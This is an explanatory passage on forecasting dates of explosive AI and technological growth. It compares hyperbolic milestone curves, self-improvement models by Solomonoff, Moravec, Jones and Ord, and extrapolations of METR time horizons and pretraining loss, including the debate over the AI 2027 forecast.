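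Modis's list is close to this pattern in places. Its early entries are 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million and 210 million years old, and three of the last four are 225, 100 and 50 years old. Both men wrote shortly after 2000, so their lists become crowded at the same point. A real acceleration or an illusion of one could produce such a list, so a good fit is poor evidence for either explanation.

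Compilers have a great deal of freedom in how they group and date milestones. Modis counts modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as one milestone, which another writer could split into five. He puts the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, in the same entry as the first trees and reptiles and dates it to 430 million years ago. Panov dates the explosion to between 590 and 510 million years ago.

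The close fit is also partly due to the logarithmic scale. The intervals range over about eight orders of magnitude, so a curve can miss a typical interval by nearly a fifth and still account for 99.9% of the variation on logarithmic axes. Only the last few milestones matter for the date, since moving the asymptote by 25 years hardly changes its distance from the invention of agriculture. A rough check is to calculate the asymptote that each recent interval implies on its own. Multiplying the interval by Korotayev's constant gives the time from the earlier milestone to the asymptote.

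| List | Earlier and later milestone | Interval | Implied asymptote date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | Renaissance, Industrial Revolution | 314 years | 2106 |
| Modis | Industrial Revolution, modern physics and cars | 125 years | 2032 |
| Modis | Modern physics and cars, DNA and the transistor | 50 years | 2003 |
| Modis | DNA and the transistor, Internet and genome | 45 years | 2042 |
| Panov | Printing and manufacture, steam and the telegraph | 335 years | 2132 |
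| Panov | Steam and the telegraph, information revolution | 115 years | 2052 |
| Panov | Information revolution, fall of the communist bloc | 41 years | 2027 |

Panov's list of milestones begins with the origin of life and ends with a political event, the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. If he had ended the last interval with an event in 2007 instead, that interval would imply an asymptote in the late 2050s.

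Other lists and methods give a wider range of dates. Panov calculated 2004 from his own list, and Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had obtained 1981. According to Roodman, François Meyer proposed a law of accelerating evolution as early as 1947 and identified four upswings in human history, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. Each interval is about 40% as long as the one before, and continuing that pattern puts the asymptote around 2190. The historian Akop Nazaretyan wrote that several researchers had independently extended the curve and obtained a date in the middle of this century. Korotayev checked and found that most of them had not calculated an asymptote.

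### The date as a turning point

Korotayev thinks the asymptote, around 2029, marks an inflexion point after which change slows, rather than a burst of progress, mainly because world population stopped following its own hyperbola decades before the asymptote. He dates the turn in both population and world output to 1973 and believes that the pace of technological change has begun to fall too. The researcher David LePoire attributes such a slowdown to more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment.

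The comparison with population is weaker than it seems because invention has no equivalent of falling birth rates, although a smaller population may produce fewer inventions. Both lists of milestones end in the 1990s with their shortest intervals, so neither can show the slowdown. Korotayev's evidence for it comes from separate studies of economic growth and innovation, mostly published before the AI systems of the 2020s.

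Modis, whose list Kurzweil used, rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. He holds that growth in nature follows S-curves, whose early half is easy to mistake for endless acceleration. He places the fastest growth in complexity at around 2000. On a symmetrical S-curve, the intervals between milestones would then lengthen roughly as they had shortened, so the milestone after the Internet might take about half a century, and later ones longer still.

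The hyperbola fitted to the same list requires new milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing. A defender could cite deep learning, large language models and the latest advances in AI. Modis could reply that these are all parts of one ongoing change, just as he counted the car, the radio and the aeroplane as one.

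## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

The asymptote dates for population, output and milestones came from curves fitted to past data. Computer scientists, and later economists, have derived asymptotes by assuming that machines will do the research that improves machines. There is no long record of this process to fit a curve to. The date of the asymptote depends on how fast computers or AI software are improving when machines take over the research, and on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

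### Solomonoff's infinity point

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while people do the research, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the research. The first doubling after the handover takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite four years after the handover.

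This is Ord's retelling of a model by Ray Solomonoff, who worked on inductive inference by machines. The original is slightly more complicated because it includes money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R for yearly spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys the equivalent of the whole human community. His equations are

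dc/dt = R·x

d(log x)/dt = k·c

Spending adds researchers, and the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set k at 0.173 so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Eliminating x gives

dc/dt = R + k·(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with B = 1. The community therefore becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about 4.6 years if R = 1, 11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.5 years if R = 0.01. Each tenfold cut in spending delays the asymptote by only six to ten years, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

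To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equal to the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1 and puts the asymptote in 2036. Solomonoff thought that infinities in science usually show where equations break down, but he considered it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He compared the effect to a century of advances, from relativity and the car to lasers and large computers, arriving in a single year.

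The calculation covers only hardware. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take 1 to 50 years. A modern transcriber of the essay adds up his milestones and dates the last one to between 2022 and 2076.

Computing became cheaper much faster than Solomonoff assumed. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar was already doubling every two years in the 1950s and 1960s. With prices halving every two years, Solomonoff's equations would have put the asymptote in 2012, when no machine could do a computer scientist's work at any price. A hardware trend can predict the date of this kind of takeoff only if the software is ready by the time the hardware is affordable.

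In an afterword, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of brain-like hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, but overestimated by at least as much the size of machine needed to match the scientific community. Scientists share ideas through speech, a narrow channel, whereas all parts of one machine can share everything in detail. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to be far more than n times as productive. Economists have usually assumed that a research team n times as large is less than n times as productive.

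### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's objection

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left money out. He used W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W in suitable units. If people alone add knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = V and V = −1/t, which goes to infinity at t = 0. In the case he considered most realistic, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them:

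dW/dt = 1 + V

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

This curve also goes to infinity at t = 0, but for a long time it hardly differs from Moore's law. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. Ten years before the asymptote, the computers' help makes speed grow only 3% faster. Four years before, speed grows 33% faster, and two years before, when computers contribute as much as people, it grows twice as fast. A forecaster with noisy data would have little chance of noticing the feedback until the last few years.

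Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic. It suits independent innovations that multiply each other's effect, such as a better sorting algorithm and a denser kind of circuit, but much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, including e^√W, and the asymptote remained. It disappeared when speed grew only in proportion to knowledge (V = W, or B = 0). It returned with V = W² (B = 1), which would apply if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. In 1999 he found the cases in between too hard to solve, and he settled them only with his equations of 2003.

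Kurzweil disagreed in a three-way exchange with Moravec and Vinge that year. He preferred his doubly exponential law, dy/dt = k·y·log y, because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

His doubt says little about which law applies in the years before an asymptote, when both laws give finite and very similar results. Moravec solved two versions that start from y = 1:

- dy/dt = y·(1 + log y) gives y = e^(e^t − 1), which has no asymptote.
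- dy/dt = y·(1 + log y)² gives y = e^(t/(1−t)), which goes to infinity at t = 1.

A tenth of the way to that asymptote, the two quantities differ by less than 1%. A fifth of the way there, they are 1.25 and 1.28. Halfway there, the second is 42% larger, but neither has yet doubled twice.

Kendiukhov modelled the change from human to machine researchers as a sudden switch. Human engineers of constant ability I improve AI exponentially until its level, A, equals I. AI then takes over the engineering, and dA/dt = k·A². He used processor performance, doubling every eighteen months, as a rough measure of AI, and assumed that humans were a hundred times ahead. AI would then catch up in ten years. Its growth rate at that point is 46% a year, so the remaining-time formula for B = 1 gives another 2.2 years, for a total of about 12. A tenfold error in the assumed human lead shifts the result by only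 five years.

Kendiukhov offered these figures as an illustration. The short final phase follows from assuming that each increase in A speeds up research by the same proportion and that improvements never get harder to find.

### The economists' exponent

The growth economist Charles Jones dealt with the growing difficulty of research in 1995. His equation for the level of technology, A, is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

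L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much researchers get in one another's way, for instance by duplicating work. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same team achieves half the growth rate once technology is four times as advanced. Growth therefore keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays constant. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the number of people had grown.

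To apply this to AI, economists let A be the computational efficiency of AI software, which determines how much research work a given amount of computing can do. If AI does all the research, L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, the feedback exponent B is λ − β. When A doubles, the additional AI labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. The growth curve has a vertical asymptote if λ is larger than β.

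The next table assumes that β is 0.5 and that efficiency first doubles in six months.

| λ | B | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time to asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +41% | 20 months | 20.5 months |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | +15% | 35 months | 46 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 60 months | Never |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −13% | 121 months | Never |

Even without an asymptote, automation could make progress much faster, because AI labour might be far more plentiful than human labour from the start. The amount of labour affects how long the first doubling takes, which the exponent doesn't determine.

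Ord calls the process an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", since A measures how efficiently AI systems work, not how intelligent they are. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But unlimited efficiency would not necessarily produce a system that is good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and performance may plateau in subjects without such checks.

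### What is known about λ and β

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that research effort has improved AI algorithms fast enough that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In Jones's terms, λ could be larger than β.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* provides some support for this. It estimates the returns to software research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models as a number r, where r = 1 corresponds to B = 0. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the range of estimates also includes values below 1. The data on research effort and the resulting progress are also very imperfect.

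Better data would not be enough to give a date, because steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If A grows at a constant rate, the effect of adding researchers must cancel the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. If software efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles once, λ is twice β, and there is an asymptote. But λ = 1 with β = 0.5 fits this growth as well as λ = 0.2 with β = 0.1. B is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so from the same starting growth rate the asymptote is five times as far away in the second case.

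To separate the two exponents, researchers need data from periods when effort changed abruptly or from experiments that change it deliberately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as future work.

Better AI can also speed up its own development through two hardware loops, by helping to design better chips and to build more of them. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates the odds that each loop would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements, and the first implies that B for software alone is as likely to be below 0 as above it.

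*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such feedback loops in one model. An advance in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop would be enough. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automated software research together with 5% automation in other sectors leads to an asymptote within six years.

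The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, so a calendar date requires a separate forecast of when that will happen. Davidson and colleagues also considered bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI can't yet do and that hold up the rest of the work. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, but that pace is also an assumption. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the condition for acceleration in a model with economic feedback has not yet been estimated empirically.

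### Ord's theorem about generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI system immediately sped up the research on its successor. Ord objects that the feedback arrives in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the howl well enough. For an AI system that has to design and train its successor, a step may last months or years.

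Whether improvements take effect continuously or in steps can make a large difference. Under the law dy/dt = y², with y starting at 1 and time measured in years, the continuous curve goes to infinity after one year. If improvements take effect only once a year, each year adds the square of the current value, and y goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. With monthly steps, y is about 7 after one year and passes a million in the eighteenth month. Both stepwise versions grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity, because only finitely many steps fit before any date and each step adds a finite amount.

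The time that each round takes, the generation time, therefore matters as much as the gain. Ord writes T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for successive generation times, and proves that the curve has an asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds are complete by any date, so capability is still finite then, however large the gain per round. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every level before then.

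A model in which AI speeds up its own development can have a vertical asymptote even if each round of improvement adds less capability than the one before. In one example, the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes 80% as long as the previous one. The rounds take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, which add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Capability starts at 1, and round n adds 1/n. These gains shrink, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so capability approaches infinity as time approaches five years.

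If the nth round of a loop takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on) and each round doubles capability, the time per round again shrinks towards zero. But the times add up to 12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) months, which is infinite, so the growth curve has no vertical asymptote.

| Rounds completed | Loop with an asymptote: months elapsed | Capability | Loop without an asymptote: months elapsed | Capability |
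|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 3.9 | 35.1 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 6.2 | 62.2 | about 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 8.5 | 89.8 | about 10^301 |

The loop without an asymptote has grown far more by any date that anyone could observe. The loop with an asymptote has gained little by the end of its hundredth round, a fraction of a second before the asymptote, and almost all its growth comes after that. Whether a loop has an asymptote is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous or transformative it would be.

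The boundary in the theorem is the same one that the integral test gives for continuous growth. Generation times that shrink like 1/n are too slow to have a finite sum, while 1/n^1.01 is fast enough. Solomonoff's model meets this condition because each doubling of speed halves the next generation time. Moravec calculated that a much slower speed-up would be enough. It is too slow if the machines of generation n are n times as fast as the first, but fast enough if they are n² times as fast.

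Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. A loop with a fixed generation time of a year can gain so much more each year that its doubling time shrinks towards zero, as in the example that went from 1 to 3.3 million. Its growth has no vertical asymptote, but a chart of its doubling times could be mistaken for evidence of an asymptote.

### The floor and the expected course of an explosion

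Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Of the loops that could contribute, redesigning the software scaffold around a model takes seconds, improving pretraining (the long first stage of training on large amounts of data) takes months, and developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet process that prints the most advanced chips takes decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon exhaust the possible gains unless the model inside it also improved.

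The chip loops may be the most likely to keep accelerating, but they also include some of the slowest steps, so they are less useful for an explosion than Forethought's odds suggest.

If there is a floor below which the generation time can't fall, the theorem rules out an asymptote. When each round also improves capability by a constant percentage, growth settles into an exponential at the floor. Suppose that a round improves capability by 50%. At one round a year, capability grows 1.5-fold a year, while at one round a month it grows about 130-fold. Ord therefore considers the following course plausible:

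1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed, so the growth rate climbs. This phase is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth continues as a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off in an S-curve.

The floor also determines how misleading an asymptote date fitted to the second phase would be. Suppose the first round takes 13 weeks, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and each round improves capability by 50%. Without a floor, the asymptote comes after 130 weeks.

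| Generation time | Rounds completed in 130 weeks | Capability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 13 weeks | 10 | 58 times |
| Falls to a floor of one month | 20 | about 3,300 times |
| Falls to a floor of one week | 34 | about 1 million times |

If each cycle of the loop takes at least one week, the loop follows the curve for 120 of the 130 weeks before the asymptote, and the date of the asymptote is a fair guide to when capability becomes enormous. If each cycle takes at least one month, the loop falls behind the curve after about 90 weeks.

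Ord does not conclude that self-improvement is safe. Even if automation only made AI progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, safety research, public debate and regulation might not speed up by as much.

### Retraining and the replies of the explosion modellers

Eth and Davidson had considered a related difficulty in 2025. Training an AI system from scratch takes months, and many improvements to algorithms need experiments that use a lot of computation. They still thought a runaway loop was possible, because more efficient algorithms also speed up training and experiments. A system that shortened the training of its successor would also shorten the generation time, as Ord's theorem requires. They argued for a large acceleration over a limited range, which Ord's theorem allows, and did not suppose that it could continue indefinitely.

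The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how far and how fast generation times can fall. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examined this with a standard growth model and estimates of the diminishing returns to software research. It found that an explosion lasting less than 10 months would be much more plausible if the most advanced training runs had already shortened to a month or less by the time AI research was fully automated. With three-month runs, only three successive generations would fit into 10 months.

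Developers can achieve gains without training a new model, by making an existing one cheaper to run or improving it with further training and better tools. Forethought's analysis left these gains out and noted that they could allow a very fast takeoff. Ord's point about scaffolds weakens this reply, because repeated changes around an unchanged model are likely to reach a limit. Neither side has yet measured where that limit is.

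The evidence on generation times inside AI companies is mixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a July 2025 forecast by Emberson and Edelman that the most advanced training runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027. If the runs were still getting longer in 2025, that part of the loop was moving away from an asymptote. But a company can choose a longer run to use more computing, so the length of its runs does not show how short they could be.

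AI has taken over parts of the work between training runs. Ord lists systems that write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, which could shorten the design stage. Each round consists of a design stage and a training run, so automating design alone can't make a round shorter than its training run, unless several teams work on overlapping generations.

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. These figures would show whether the generation time is falling and, over several generations, whether it is approaching a floor. They could not prove that an asymptote is coming, because both conditions in the theorem concern infinitely many future rounds. Likewise, an estimate of B above 0 over some range is evidence for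 an explosion but not proof.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible. He thinks much depends on what AI research requires. Current models may be able to do it if progress comes mainly from trying small changes to existing designs and keeping those that work. But they have not yet shown that they can produce rare new ideas as big as neural networks, which progress might require instead. The equations use λ and β to represent both cases, although if small changes ran out, progress would be limited by how quickly people or machines could find the next big idea.

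## Dates read from measured AI progress

The self-improvement equations give no date until someone measures their exponents. Many forecasters instead measure what AI systems can do and extend the curve. They most often use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article critical of the measure.

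### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
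2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

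The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long agents work, since agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. An agent may still fail some tasks of that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are like new hires, who lack the background knowledge of someone who already does the job.

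METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table adds two later measurements, one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| AI model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
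| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at 8 hours or more. Once an agent succeeds at most of the tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies near or beyond the longest of them, so the result depends largely on the shape of the curve METR chooses. According to METR's *Impact of modelling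 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

On 20 November, METR published a new set of measurements in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the new set includes much longer tasks, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

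The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On an exponential curve, that factor is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace.

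### Whether the doubling time is shrinking

METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the decline could reflect super-exponential growth. It could also reflect a single speed-up, because each later starting point leaves out more of the slow years.

A single change in the pace of progress would have a plausible cause. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time developers started training "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, and making heavier use of reinforcement learning. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration.

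*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year on recent models. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. The November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold a year, so it shows neither a drop nor further acceleration.

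METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. The comparison excludes later models, which account for most of the fast growth.

### An infinite horizon after ten doubling times

If the first doubling of the horizon takes a time T and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to a finite total of T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T, like the shrinking rounds in Ord's theorem. The horizon becomes infinite at the end of that time. The total is 20T if the reduction is 5% per doubling and 6.7T if it is 15%. This is hyperbolic growth with a small feedback exponent B. In the 10% case, each doubling takes 10% of the time remaining, which corresponds to B = 0.15.

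The formula does not include the starting horizon, so a system that could handle one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could handle week-long tasks, provided that their next doublings took equally long.

The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months. A work year is taken as 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Months to one work year | Months to 100 work years | Infinite horizon |
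|---|---|---|---|
| the same time | 20 | 44 | never |
| 5% less time | 18 | 34 | November 2032 |
| 10% less time | 16 | 26 | November 2029 |
| 15% less time | 14 | 21 | November 2028 |

All four curves reach a work year within six months of one another, so the choice of curve matters little for forecasting that level. At 100 work years, the dates differ by almost two years. The asymptote dates depend entirely on how fast the doubling time shrinks, which existing measurements can barely detect. A second doubling would take 3.6 months under the first assumption and 3.2 under the third, a difference of less than two weeks, and release dates are more irregular than that.

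### *AI 2027*, its critic and its successor

The best-known forecast to use such a curve accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, with the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does all the coding work of the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon to the level they thought such a system would need. In many of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. They argued that longer tasks eventually stop demanding new skills, so going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

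This method gave a median of 2027. The forecasters' overall estimates were later because they also allowed for obstacles outside the model. If the first doubling takes about four and a half months from March 2025 and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the forecast. The main complaint was that the super-exponential curve had little support in argument or data. Because the curve reaches infinity at a date set by the doubling time, the starting horizon made very little difference to the result, although the method was supposed to rest on a measured horizon. titotal also pointed out that the simulated curves fitted METR's past measurements badly, partly because the model added a further speed-up from AI doing research. titotal offered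 no alternative date and argued that the evidence did not support a precise one.

Lifland, replying for the forecasters, acknowledged several of the technical errors and corrected the model, which moved its dates somewhat later. But he defended the super-exponential curve. He argued that a system that can do whatever people can do, on tasks of any length, has an infinite time horizon, so if such a system will exist at some date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

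The measurements since then fit both kinds of curve. Starting from one hour in early 2025, the 10% rule with a first doubling of four and a half months gives about 48 hours in November 2026, close to the reported work week. A constant doubling time of four and a half months gives only 22 hours, but one of 3.8 months gives almost 40 hours and fits just as well.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model. This model projects the computing power and research effort that go into AI, includes AI systems' own contributions to the research, and converts the resulting progress into a time horizon, rather than extending the horizon directly along the calendar. Its estimates put the full automation of coding around the start of the 2030s, about three years later than before, mostly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. A simpler version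 by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, has eight parameters and puts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the original scenario, its recent updates and extensions of METR's chart all overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites data that companies have begun to publish about their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

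These figures imply that the 50% horizon in OpenAI's research is between two and three hours, less than a tenth of the work-week horizon on METR's tasks. They also imply that it doubled every three to five months, in line with METR's trend. But the success rate now declines more gradually as tasks get longer, so the same curves imply that the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to about 16. Naam bases his case on the 80% level, where growth between June and October was far below the projections. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curves to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reports.

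If the curve is exponential, starting from OpenAI's figure of two or three hours instead of a work week would delay every threshold date by about fifteen months. Under the 10% rule, the asymptote date would not change.

### When the measure creates the asymptote

Lifland's argument for an infinite horizon is sound within its limits, but Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that the meaning of an asymptote depends on the measure. Mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a serious mistake, goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. A system that never fails at a fixed kind of work is useful, but it may be unable to do anything else.

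Suppose that an AI agent has a 7% chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and that developers reduce the rate by one percentage point a month. The failure rate follows a straight line to zero, and nothing about it is explosive. The mean time between failures is one divided by the rate:

| Month | Failures per hour | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 14 hours |
| 4 | 3% | 33 hours |
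| 6 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 6.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |
| 7 | 0 | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with B = 1. If failures are equally likely in every hour, the 50% time horizon is always 0.69 times the mean time between failures, so both become infinite in the same month. If the failure rate halved every few months, both would grow exponentially and never become infinite. If the failure rate stopped falling at 0.5% an hour, the mean time between failures would level off at 200 hours.

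Taking the logarithm of a quantity cannot remove an asymptote, as the example of chess ratings showed, but dividing by something that falls to zero can create one. An infinite time horizon therefore differs from infinite technology or output in the economists' equations. It would mean that AI systems complete tasks of any length at least half the time, which skilled people with enough time can also do. The asymptote date would then be a kind of threshold date, marking when AI catches up with a human standard.

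Such a system could still be transformative, since many copies of it could work on long projects at high speed. What happened next would depend on the feedback from AI research, which a chart of the horizon can't show.

### The record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, pretraining loss (or log-perplexity), which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text after pretraining. Lower values are better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports this loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

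Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

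This is strong evidence that loss began to fall faster, but it does not favour a curve with an asymptote, because neither straight line has one. An asymptote would require the pace to keep rising, which a single break followed by less than a year of data cannot show. Loss also can't become infinite as it improves, because it can't fall below zero.

Some other measure derived from loss might still have an asymptote. Pachocki writes that loss has an unknown floor, set by whatever is truly unpredictable in the data, and expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. Ability could then be measured as 1/(loss − floor). If loss kept falling from 0.76 at the recent pace, that quantity would become infinite after about one year with a floor of 0.6, 20 months with a floor of 0.5, and three years with a floor of 0.3. No such date can be calculated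 while the floor is unknown.

Dates are easier to calculate when there is a specific threshold to reach. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months at the recent pace and more than three years at the old one.
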